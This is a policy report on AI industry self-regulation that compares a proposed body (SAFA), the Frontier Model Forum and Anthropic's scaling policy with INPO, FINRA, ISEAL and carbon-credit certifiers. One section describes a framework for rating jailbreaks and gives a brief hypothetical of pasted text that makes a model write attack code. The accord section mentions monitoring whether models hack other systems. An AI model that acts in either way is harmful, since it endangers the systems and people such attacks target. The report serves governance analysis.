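The founders could easily fill some of the gaps in the right-hand column without a government's help. They could give outsiders most of the board seats, publish drafts for comment, and sign contracts that allow SAFA to fine them. Each could also deposit money in advance, so that collecting a fine would not depend on the offender's willingness to pay.

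SAFA cannot make membership compulsory, so a company it fined could pay, leave and still be free to sell its models. Large customers could put some pressure on companies to stay by buying only from members, much as some retailers buy only FSC-certified timber. But three companies that make the leading models have more bargaining power than a sawmill has over its customers.

Companies would also lose a neutral place to appeal, so an accused member could be judged by a panel of its competitors, as it probably would be at the FMF. American courts take this danger seriously even at FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision.

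### Why self-regulators need a threat

Industry bodies have a reason to enforce weakly even if none of their members wants to cheat. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a body that investigates fraud and acts only for its members' welfare. The body chooses laxer enforcement than customers would, because weak enforcement limits price competition.

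A simplified example shows how. Suppose a broker could steal $100 from a client, and would lose both the stolen money and its fee if caught. It gains nothing by stealing if:

fee ≥ (1 − chance of detection) × (fee + $100)

If investigators catch 80 per cent of thefts, a fee of $25 is enough to deter a broker from stealing. If they catch only half, the fee must be $100. Clients who understand this will distrust any broker who charges less, so competition cannot push fees below $100. The members therefore gain from a weak investigator, up to the point where clients stop using brokers.

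The result changes if the government might investigate too. Members would rather deal with their own body than with a stricter government investigation, so their body enforces just enough to keep the government out. The government may then never have to act, and an observer could mistakenly conclude that its power was unnecessary.

AI developers probably need this threat more than brokers do. In the model, wary clients limit how lax the body can be, but a dangerous AI system may harm people who were never the developer's customers and so cannot protect themselves by choosing another developer.

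The threat of federal regulation is currently weak. Trump has called warnings about AI risks "hoaxes". Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the federal testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Tam's *United States* notes that bipartisan bills for compulsory audits and incident reports have yet to become law. State audit laws are a more immediate threat, and the companies may prefer SAFA's rules to a different set in each state.

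### The nuclear operators' counter-case

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a strong example of an industry body that became strict without legal powers of its own. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the country belongs to it. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO shows the grades to the companies' chief executives together, which puts peer pressure on those whose plants did poorly. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

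Nuclear operators had a strong reason to care about safety at each other's plants, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. AI developers may be in a similar position, since one company's disaster could bring harsh laws for all.

But the power companies mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an operator lost nothing by teaching another how to run a safer reactor. AI companies compete for the same customers, so a safety test that delays one company's model helps its rivals. They can fairly easily share a method for blocking dangerous requests, but agreeing on a rule that delays releases is much harder.

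INPO also had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner didn't fix the problems. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after operators were found asleep on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left. So INPO is only a partial exception to the economists' argument. Its inspections went further than fear of the government alone would explain, but at Peach Bottom they had little effect until the government acted.

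INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which probably helps engineers speak openly. Outsiders can rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public reports instead. If SAFA also kept its reports confidential, the public would have much less information.

### Barriers to entry and open models

Aiden Gomez, a critic of SAFA who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. In November Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories promised to follow common technical standards. Google, one of SAFA's three planners, did not sign.

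Compliance costs can shut out newcomers even if every rule is sensible. If tests and audits cost $20 million per model, that would be 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of one earning $40 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this argument about regulation in general, and calls open-source models the greatest long-term challenge to companies like Anthropic.

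Open models also pose a technical problem, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone can then run a copy. A rule that required a company to monitor every user or shut a model down remotely would in effect ban open release. Such a ban might be justified for a very dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies, but companies that sell closed models should not make that decision alone.

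The timing adds to the suspicion, because open-weight models trail the best closed American ones by just over four months, according to a Mozilla estimate cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. In the same article, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute points to the labs' commercial motive but says he thinks many of their safety concerns are genuine.

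SAFA's planners can reply that small firms would be exempt until their models became powerful enough to matter. That answers most of the cost objection, but a challenger that reached the frontier would still have to follow rules it had no part in writing. One remedy would be to reserve seats for small firms, as FINRA does. Another would be to adopt standards from a more open process, such as the one in ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which invited government, academia and civil society as well as industry.

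### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint promise to slow development could count as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing legal protections for joint research cover it only in part. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse.

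SAFA and the slowdown raise different legal problems, though people often discuss them together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques with exchanging cyber threat information, which federal agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Agreements on release dates, training budgets or the pace of progress are much riskier. SAFA's incident reports would carry less antitrust risk, and its auditor certification probably would too. A rule that every model must undergo eight weeks of testing would be harder to classify, because it is a safety standard that also delays every competitor's product.

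Current and former antitrust officials mostly think an exemption is unnecessary, including Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Stanley Woodward, a senior Justice Department official, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One thought a standards body could work under current law, and another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

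The Supreme Court decided such a case in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched this programme in July 2026, but a month later it withdrew a letter from 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter also doesn't stop private parties from suing. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that a lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

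Without federal oversight, SAFA's founders would also lack much of the protection from antitrust suits that brokers' self-regulators have. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off his connections to its members without explanation, because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC did have power over those.

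### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report on SAFA, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on frontier AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into other systems
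2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The accord has wider support than SAFA because it includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs had opposed the federal plan. But it does not create a body to run it. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and does not specify who the auditors are or what they must test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense over time.

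The accord requires auditors but doesn't specify who qualifies, and SAFA would certify them. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) supports such rules, arguing that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that letting companies choose auditors without a government licence is an advantage. But a strict auditor could lose its client, as in forest and carbon auditing. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If SAFA certified auditors, the companies they audit would also decide, through their own organisation, whether those auditors could keep working.

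The accord may still have some legal effect because, as the Cato Institute notes, the FTC could act against a company that broke a public promise. The FTC would have a clear case against a signatory that never hired an auditor, but a much weaker one against a company whose controls were less "robust" than they should have been. If SAFA wrote specific benchmarks and its members publicly promised to meet them, the FTC would have definite commitments to enforce.

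## The ISEAL code as a yardstick for all the bodies

SAFA's planners could borrow rules for running a standard-setter from sustainability schemes. ISEAL, a London-based membership association, publishes a code of good practice for sustainability standard-setters. It wrote the code with coffee, fish and timber in mind, but much of it would suit any body that wants outsiders to trust its rules.

### How the code came about

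Certification and accreditation organisations set up ISEAL in 2002. IFOAM, the international federation of organic farming movements, took part early on and listed seven other participants, including FSC, the Rainforest Alliance, the Marine Stewardship Council and the federation behind the Fairtrade label. PEFC was not on the list. Several of the organisations behind the code therefore ran schemes that would later be judged against it.

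ISEAL's income includes membership fees, grants (some from the Swiss government), and sales of training and subscriptions. Open Charities' *Iseal Alliance* records that ISEAL registered as a charity in England and Wales in July 2022.

ISEAL published its first code, on writing standards, in 2004. A code on measuring impacts followed in 2010 and one on assurance, its word for auditing and the checks on auditors, in 2012. ISEAL merged the three codes after two rounds of consultation and records that its board approved the single text on 29 November 2023. It took effect in March 2024, and members that already met the old codes had 18 months to adapt. Version 1.1 came out in September 2025 with only editorial and other minor changes, and ISEAL has promised the next review by March 2028.

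### What the code requires

Seven groups of requirements in ISEAL's *Code of Good Practice for Sustainability Systems* (2023) matter most for capture and credibility:

- Balanced decisions. The group that decides what a standard says must be open to everyone with an interest and must include people whom the scheme affects. Its voting thresholds must stop any one group from controlling decisions.
- Consultation. A new standard needs at least two rounds of public comment, and a revision needs at least one. ISEAL's guidance suggests 60 days for the first round and 30 for the second. The standard-setter must then publish the comments, or accurate summaries, and explain how it considered each material issue.
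- Revision. The standard-setter must review every standard at least once every five years. If it leaves one unchanged, it must publish its reasons.
- Complaints. Anyone with an interest can complain about a certified firm, an auditor or the scheme itself. Someone must investigate within a set time and tell the complainant the result, and the scheme must regularly publish a summary of closed cases.
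- Oversight of auditors. Someone independent of the auditors must assess them and have the authority to act against those that break the rules. Accreditation bodies must also conform to ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for their work.
- Monitoring of impacts. Every five years, the standard-setter must publish at least one finding on each of several topics, including whether certified firms improve and whether the scheme does unintended harm. Some of this research must try to separate the scheme's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.
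- Claims. Anything that the scheme or its users say about results must be clear, relevant and accurate. The standard-setter must look for misuse and withdraw permission from offenders.

The rule on control is open to interpretation. Each FSC chamber can block any change, which amounts to control whenever the existing rules suit that chamber. FSC has passed ISEAL's evaluation, so the evaluators presumably don't count a veto as control.

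### How ISEAL judges compliance, and who has passed

ISEAL has two levels of recognition. According to ISEAL's *Our membership*, Community Members follow a code of conduct, submit annual progress reports and must, within three years, have a system for monitoring their results. A member becomes Code Compliant only after an independent evaluation against the ISEAL code, and needs regular re-evaluation to keep that status.

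| Body | Status with ISEAL |
|---|---|
| FSC | Code Compliant |
| Gold Standard | Code Compliant |
| PEFC | Not a member |
| Verra | Unconfirmed |

The entries for FSC and Gold Standard come from the member list on ISEAL's website in August 2025. FSC, Gold Standard and Verra were all absent from ISEAL's list of suspended and withdrawn members in May 2026. Verra's absence shows that it had not recently lost or given up an ISEAL status, but not that it ever had one.

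PEFC's absence from ISEAL is weak evidence of the quality of its scheme, because membership is voluntary and PEFC may not have wanted to join an association that its main rival helped to shape. The national accreditation bodies that oversee PEFC's auditors follow ISO/IEC 17011, the standard named in ISEAL's code. PEFC might find the code's rule on balanced decisions harder to meet, since its national systems need the support of forest owners.

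In September 2025, ISEAL suspended both of the Sustainable Eel Group's ISEAL statuses. According to ISEAL, the group had failed to tell it promptly about legal proceedings or other developments that could affect its reputation, and about changes that could affect its compliance. These were all failures to report, which suggests that ISEAL depends heavily on what its members tell it between evaluations. In the three years to May 2026, ISEAL did not permanently withdraw either status from any member, but three members left voluntarily and a fourth gave up its Code Compliant status.

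### Scores for the FMF and Anthropic's policy

The table applies the code to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the developer safety framework described earlier. The scores are this report's own and are based on public documents. A requirement is "met" if the documents show everything required, "partly met" if they show some of it, "not met" if they show an arrangement that falls short, and "no public evidence" if they don't address it. Consultation has two rows because holding a consultation and answering the comments are separate duties.

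| Requirement | FMF | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced decisions | Not met: every director named in its annual report works for a member company | Not met: executives propose changes and the company's board approves them |
| Public consultation | Partly met: it has invited comments on one framework | Not met: the procedure for changes has no public comment round |
| Published responses | No public evidence: it promises to review comments, not to publish them | Not met: it lists its changes but has no comments to answer |
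| Regular revision | Partly met: it promises to update one framework but sets no date | Met: five versions took effect between February and July 2026 |
| Complaints | No public evidence | Partly met: employees can report breaches anonymously, but outsiders have no formal route |
| Oversight of auditors | Not met: it has no auditors | Partly met: a trust approves some outside reviewers, but nobody accredits them |
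| Monitoring of impacts | No public evidence: it plans tests of one framework | Partly met: it reports regularly on risks from its own models |
| Claims | No public evidence | Partly met: it has promised yearly outside reviews of whether it followed its procedures |

Anthropic's policy scores better than the FMF, although a company's rules for itself are usually the weakest kind of standard. The policy commits Anthropic to take specific actions and let someone check them, while the FMF mostly publishes advice, which leaves less to score. Anthropic does worst on the rows about who writes the rules.

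When a body has published nothing on a point, the relevant document may just be private. The FMF's bylaws could contain a complaints procedure, for example. But someone harmed by a member's model could not use a procedure they had never heard of, so in practice an unpublished complaints procedure is much the same as none.

The revision row makes both bodies look better than they should. ISEAL's five-year limit is meant to keep standards from going stale, and an organisation founded in 2023 cannot have broken it yet. The oldest item on the Frontier Model Forum's publication list, a brief on red teaming (testing a model by attacking it), dates from October 2023 and would need a review by October 2028. Anthropic has the opposite problem of frequent revisions, which ISEAL's code addresses only in part, by requiring adequate notice before changes take effect.

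Other developers would get different scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited OpenAI with strong external testing, but recommended that the company end its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group and make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable. Under ISEAL's code, requirements must likewise be auditable, verifiable or measurable.

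### The consultation row in full: rating jailbreaks

The FMF gets a partial mark for consultation because of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a method for judging how serious it is when someone gets around a model's safeguards against hacking. In *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the Frontier Model Forum explains that organisations without a common method may rate the same jailbreak differently and waste effort on minor ones.

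The framework combines scores in four categories:

- capability gain
- capability scope
- ease of deployment
- ease of discovery.

Suppose one jailbreak takes hours of expert work and gets a model to explain an old, well-known software flaw. Another is a short text that anyone can paste in to make the model write working attack code for many kinds of system. The framework should place the second in a much higher tier so that developers fix it sooner.

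Consultation matters here because the scale will measure its drafters' own failures, and a developer whose model has just been broken would prefer a low rating. Anthropic's head of public affairs credited the FMF's staff and security experts at member companies with putting the framework together. The announcement quotes approving executives from five of the six members and nobody from outside.

The FMF invited comments by email until 21 December 2026. ISEAL's requirements break down as follows:

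1. Two rounds. The FMF has announced one, and opened it when it released Version 1.0, not on an earlier draft. It does call that version preliminary. If Version 1.0 counts as the draft, the FMF is halfway there, but if it counts as the standard, no public consultation came before it.
2. Enough time. The announcement gives the closing date but not the opening one. To last the suggested 60 days, the round had to open by 22 October.
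3. Open to everyone. The FMF invites "external experts and organizations", which is broad but leaves out ordinary users.
4. An effort to reach under-represented groups. The announcement mentions none. Small hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software are obvious candidates, since attackers often target them and they may not follow the FMF's website.
5. Published comments and reasons. The FMF says it will review feedback "in consultation with our members" and use what is relevant. It does not promise to publish the comments or explain why it rejected any.

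On the generous reading, the FMF partly meets the requirement. It could meet it fully without changing its board by publishing a summary of the comments with its reasons, then taking comments for 30 days on a draft of the next version.

Following the code takes time. The Responsible Jewellery Council, which is Code Compliant, held two consultation rounds, the first opening in October 2021 and the second closing almost seven months later, in April 2022. A rating scale for hacking tools could be out of date by then. ISEAL allows urgent changes without consultation, but only to correct unintended harm from an existing standard, so a first version would not qualify. Releasing a preliminary version and consulting afterwards is a sensible solution, provided the comments can still change the result.

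### ISEAL takes money from the schemes it assesses

ISEAL would lose a scheme's membership fee if the scheme left after failing its evaluation. Code Compliant members are also eligible to take part in ISEAL's governance, according to the Aluminium Stewardship Initiative's *ISEAL Code Compliant member* page.

ISEAL has made an exception to its membership rules at least once. Its board kept two members, the Sustainable Agriculture Network and the Global Coffee Platform, after they had moved away from the combination of standards and audits on which many membership requirements depended. ISEAL cited their contributions, their past compliance and its own plan to revise the requirements, and both members agreed to be evaluated against the new ones. This could be favouritism or a fair way to treat members during a change of rules. In August 2025 the Global Coffee Platform was still a member but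 did not have the higher Code Compliant status.

Independent evaluators help, but someone has to choose and pay them, and forest and carbon audits have the same weakness. So Code Compliant status is evidence in favour of FSC and Gold Standard, but weaker evidence than an evaluation by someone with no stake in the result.

This objection weakens the table much less. ISEAL earns nothing from the FMF or Anthropic and had no part in scoring them, so its income could have affected only the wording of the code. If members' fees made the code too easy, the low scores are more telling, because neither AI body fully met even these easy requirements, except Anthropic on revision. The code may also favour schemes like those ISEAL's founders ran, with certificates, labels and audits, which would be unfair to the FMF.

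### Good procedure can produce bad results

ISEAL's code is what Parikh calls a systems-based standard, and it sets no minimum result. A scheme could consult everyone, answer every comment and still certify badly run forests. FSC has code-compliant status despite Earthsight's findings on illegal logging.

The section on monitoring partly meets the objection. Schemes must describe negative findings as well as positive ones and explain, at least every two years, what they have changed in response. But a scheme could still pass if it published a sound study showing that it had achieved nothing, along with a plan to do better.

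The same limit applies to AI, where the FMF's ratings might not predict which jailbreaks cause harm even if it scored "met" on consultation. The FMF plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. If the FMF published the results, they would be much better evidence of the framework's value than a perfect consultation. The code is more useful for spotting capture, because an outsider needs a record of who asked for what, and how the body answered, to trace a change in the rules.

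### The FMF certifies nobody

ISEAL's code applies to organisations that set sustainability standards or performance levels, enable someone to measure or verify performance against them, and allow claims about the results. The FMF writes guidance, which is only loosely a standard, and it neither enables measurement or verification nor allows claims. The code therefore does not cover the FMF, and it would be unfair to call the FMF a failed certifier.

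The FMF's score should therefore leave out the row on auditors and most of the row on claims. Companies can still benefit from telling a customer or a legislator that they are members, and the code's definition of a claim includes a firm's statement about its association with a scheme. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) states that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anyone can verify that the frameworks exist, but a reader could easily mistake this statement for a finding that they work. A short public rule on what membership does and does not imply would deal with the problem.

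The objection doesn't apply to the other six rows, because they depend on whether the results affect people outside the companies, not on whether the FMF issues certificates. If governments or insurers started using the FMF's jailbreak ratings, the scale would matter as much as many formal standards do. The FMF gets full marks on none of the six rows and partial marks on two.

SAFA would have a weaker excuse, because its reported plans include certifying auditors. However, ISEAL's code requires those who oversee auditors to be independent of the auditors, but does not explicitly require them to be independent of the firms being audited. SAFA could therefore meet that clause even if the audited companies controlled SAFA. The code's general rules on conflicts of interest and the impartiality requirements in ISO/IEC 17011 would be better grounds for objecting.

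## Carbon credit integrity: the records of Verra and Gold Standard

ISEAL's evaluation of Gold Standard mostly covered procedures, so it does not settle whether Gold Standard's credits are accurate. Several research teams have recalculated credits from Verra and Gold Standard, and their results can help show whether Gold Standard, which NGOs founded, has been more accurate.

### How researchers measure over-crediting

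Suppose a forest project's baseline predicts that 100 hectares will be lost over five years, and the project loses 30. Researchers find that a comparison area with similar forest and threats but no project loses 40 hectares over the same years.

hectares claimed = 100 − 30 = 70

hectares earned = 40 − 30 = 10

over-crediting ratio = 70 ÷ 10 = 7

share of credits that are real = 10 ÷ 70 = 14 per cent

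If each hectare holds 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the developer sells 28,000 credits (ignoring deductions) but has earned only 4,000. If the developer also overstated the carbon in the trees as 500 tonnes per hectare, it would sell 35,000 credits, almost nine times what it earned.

The project in this example lost a quarter less forest than the comparison area, which shows that a project can do some good even when most of its credits are false.

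The ratio is sensitive to the choice of comparison area, so two careful teams can reach quite different ratios for the same project. If the comparison area had lost 50 hectares, the project would have earned 20 and the ratio would be 3.5. But the credits would be accurate only if the area had lost all 100 hectares.

### Verra's forest-protection credits

In the best-known study, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) examined Verra-certified projects to avoid deforestation in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. For each project they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unprotected sites that had lost forest at the same rate as the project site before the project began. They checked each control against the last few years before the project's start and dropped project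 sites where it fitted badly.

Only eight of the 26 projects in the published sample showed any evidence of reducing deforestation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Eighteen had published enough data for the team to count their credits. Developers had expected these 18 projects to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. The team judged that 5.4 million of those, or about 6 per cent, would represent real reductions, according to CIFOR, a forestry research centre where one team member works. By November 2021 the 18 projects had issued 62 million credits, and buyers had used at least 14.6 million of them.

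Verra's *Response to New West et al Study in Science Magazine* (2023) objected that the study's sample covered only 24 of Verra's 93 registered forest-protection projects. Verra's *A Non Dogmatic Critique of West et al 2023* called the conclusions "patently unreliable". In December 2023, a group of scientists including Ed Mitchard submitted a rebuttal to *Science* and urged it to retract the paper or require major revisions, according to Ecosystem Marketplace's *Top scientists issue rebuttal to West et al paper* (2023).

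Larger samples have since weakened the complaint about sample size. In October 2025, Tang and colleagues published a study of 52 Verra projects in 14 countries, again using synthetic controls. According to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre that took part, the 48 projects with public credit data had issued up to 228 million credits by the end of 2022, of which about 35 million probably represented real reductions. About a third of the sites had significantly less deforestation than their controls, but a sixth had more.

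*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 Verra projects, 45 per cent of those that had produced credits by 2020. Thirty-six of the 44 reduced deforestation. The average project claimed 4.1 times the savings that the evaluations supported, but across all the credits the ratio was 10.7 (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5), because the largest issuers were among those that overclaimed most. Without the nine largest, the overall ratio falls to about 4. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, saved more forest than they claimed.

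These studies are not fully independent of one another. West and Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño both helped write the 2026 synthesis, and Guizar-Coutiño led two of the six evaluations in it. Another of the six uses a method developed by the Cambridge group behind the synthesis. Tang's team is separate, though, and also found that most of the credits were unsupported.

*A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2022) reached the most favourable result. It compared small squares of forest inside 40 Verra projects with matched squares outside, and found 47 per cent less deforestation inside during the first five years. Verra called the study moderately reliable and a useful contribution. But in a later comparison of 26 projects that both Guizar-Coutiño's and West's teams had studied, Guizar-Coutiño's results implied that 18.5 per cent of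 the credits were real, which means more than fivefold over-crediting. West's results implied 10.5 per cent.

Critics also argued that the global satellite maps in these studies miss deforestation that the developers' own maps detect. Swinfield and colleagues tested this on 36 projects and found the reverse. The European Union's map showed a median forest loss of 0.26 per cent a year inside the projects, while the developers reported 0.17 per cent. Under a looser definition of forest, the difference was no longer significant. The researchers could not run the same test on the areas that developers had used to set their baselines, because project documents rarely report deforestation there.

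### Where the excess forest credits came from

Verra's older rules let a developer choose a reference area, measure its past deforestation, and use a model to predict what would happen to the project's forest. Across 17 projects that had mapped their reference areas, those areas were easier to reach and had less forest than the projects. Travel time averaged more than 25 hours for one project in Peru and less than 14 for its neighboring reference area. Loggers and farmers are more likely to clear accessible land. Verra's VM0009 method, which South Pole used for the Kariba project in Zimbabwe, did not require a project and its reference area to face similar threats.

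Swinfield's team also tried to measure how much each step contributed. For the same 17 projects, the independent estimate was a median saving of 0.18 per cent of the forest a year, and the certified figure was 0.95 per cent. They replaced the ingredients of the independent estimate one at a time with the developers' own:

| Change | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|
| Independent estimate | 0.18% |
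| Use developers' figures for loss inside the project | 0.20% |
| Use developers' reference areas | 0.64% |
| Adjust for developers' maps of those areas | 0.35% |
| Use developers' predictions (the certified figure) | 0.95% |

The predictions added the most to the claims, followed by the choice of reference area. The developers' maps reduced the claims because they detected less deforestation. With only 17 projects, the exact contribution of each factor is uncertain.

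These findings do not prove that developers cheated. West and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the high baselines: poor forecasting, rules that fixed baselines for ten years while conditions changed, and deliberate inflation. But developers could choose between several approved methods, and Swinfield's team found that alternative methods or settings would often have given more credible figures. Both the developer and Verra earned more when a project received more credits, so neither had a financial reason to prefer those alternatives.

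### Cookstoves, where the two programmes overlap

Gold Standard does not issue credits for avoided deforestation, so none of these studies tested it. A fairer comparison needs a type of project that both programmes credit, and cookstoves are the best available. About 2.4 billion people cook with smoky solid fuels or kerosene. A developer gives households a more efficient stove and claims credits for the fuel they save:

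credits = stoves in use × fuel saved per stove × emissions per tonne of fuel

If the fuel is wood, only the part that does not grow back should count towards carbon dioxide savings.

Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024), in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, recalculated the credits of 51 cookstove projects in 25 countries. They chose the largest projects in the countries with the most credits, and added smaller ones at random. The projects used five crediting methods, three written by Gold Standard and two by the UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). They replaced doubtful inputs with values from published field studies, and repeated the calculation many times with values drawn from the published ranges to estimate the uncertainty of the results.

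The sample had generated 26.7 million credits, but the researchers estimated savings of only 2.9 million tonnes, an over-crediting ratio of 9.2 (interval 7.0 to 11.5).

Much of the excess crediting came from relying on what households said about their stoves. The UN's main method for efficient stoves asked households whether they had used the new stove in the past week or month. A household that said yes counted as using it all the time, with a discount if it also reported using the old one. People tend to give the answer a project visitor wants to hear. On average, projects reported that 86 per cent of the stoves were in use and that these cooked 98 per cent of their households' meals, whereas independent field studies found 58 and 52 per cent. Together, these averages imply that the new stoves cooked about 84 per cent of meals by the projects' figures and about 30 per cent by the field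 studies'.

Projects also overstated the share of the wood that would not grow back, by a factor of three on average. Better estimates had been public for eight years, but every project in the sample used a higher figure, which the rules of both Gold Standard and the CDM allowed.

| Stove or fuel | Method | Written by | Over-crediting ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charcoal | Kitchen tests | Gold Standard | 8.6 (4.5–12.8) |
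| Charcoal | Efficient stoves | CDM | 21.0 (12.7–29.4) |
| Firewood | Kitchen tests | Gold Standard | 8.9 (0–26.9) |
| Firewood | Simplified | Gold Standard | 19.8 (2.5–37.2) |
| Firewood | Efficient stoves | CDM | 23.5 (0–49.3) |
| Bottled gas | Kitchen tests | Gold Standard | 5.9 (0–16.3) |
| Ethanol | Fuel switch | CDM | 5.4 (3.2–7.6) |
| Wood pellets | Metered | Gold Standard | 1.5 (0.6–2.4) |

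Gold Standard's kitchen-test method requires staff to weigh the fuel that a sample of households uses over several days. It was more accurate than the CDM's method for efficient stoves on both firewood and charcoal. The charcoal result is clearer because the intervals barely overlap, but it covers only seven projects under one method and three under the other. Gold Standard's simplified method, which requires no kitchen tests, was almost as inaccurate as the CDM's. The metered method, which tracks fuel use in every household, was by far the most accurate. It dates only from late 2021, and the three projects in the sample had apparently not yet received any credits under it, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the credits that Gold Standard had already issued.

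The table compares methods by the body that wrote them, which is not quite the same as comparing the programmes, because Verra and Gold Standard both accepted CDM methods and the study groups its results by method and stove. Verra's *Statement on New Cookstoves Study* (2024) correctly points out that the study reviewed only Gold Standard and CDM methods, so it did not test the cookstove methods Verra wrote itself. But Verra chose to issue credits under the CDM's methods, so it shares responsibility for the results. Verra also said that it no longer registered projects that relied exclusively on the CDM's method for efficient stoves.

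Gold Standard called the research flawed and out of line with the wider literature, and argued that it had not found any actual over-estimation. The criticism has some merit, because the researchers mostly replaced the projects' figures with averages from elsewhere and did not revisit the households, and a particular project could have persuaded more people than usual to use their stoves. But the one randomised trial of a credited project, a CDM project in India, supports the researchers. The 96 households that received new stoves did not use significantly less fuel than the 91 that did not, and two-fifths of the households with new stoves kept using their old ones. Some people who work on stove projects also agree that many projects over-credit and that the methods urgently need improvement (Roth, Masera and colleagues, 2024, *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting*).

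### Project types, and what they hide

Comparing the overall records of Verra and Gold Standard would be misleading, because they credit different mixes of projects. Suppose two programmes are equally strict, and under both, 10 per cent of forest credits and 50 per cent of landfill-gas credits are real. If 80 per cent of one programme's credits come from forests and the rest from landfills, 18 per cent of its credits are real. If the other programme credits only landfills, half of its credits are real. The second programme looks almost three times as accurate, although both are equally strict.

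In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), Probst, Toetzke and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had issued 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued worldwide. They estimated that 812 million of these probably did not represent real reductions, and found that results differed by project type.

| Project type | Share of credits that are real | Whose projects |
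|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 0% | CDM, in China |
| Improved forest management | 0% | California's state programme |
| Cookstoves | 10.8% | Mainly Verra and Gold Standard |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16.4% | Another UN scheme, in Russia |
| Avoided deforestation | 24.7% | Verra |
| Destroying HFC-23, a refrigerant by-product | 68.3% | Both UN schemes |

The zeros mean that researchers found no statistically significant reduction, and counting them as exactly zero probably makes the total look somewhat worse than it is. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments*, a 2025 review of earlier reviews, relies heavily on this study for its harsh assessment of carbon credits, so it adds little separate evidence.

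Governments ran or authorised the programmes in four of the six rows, and most of them did no better than the private ones. Operators at the Russian plants abruptly produced more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. Over-crediting is evidently not limited to bodies that industry founded.

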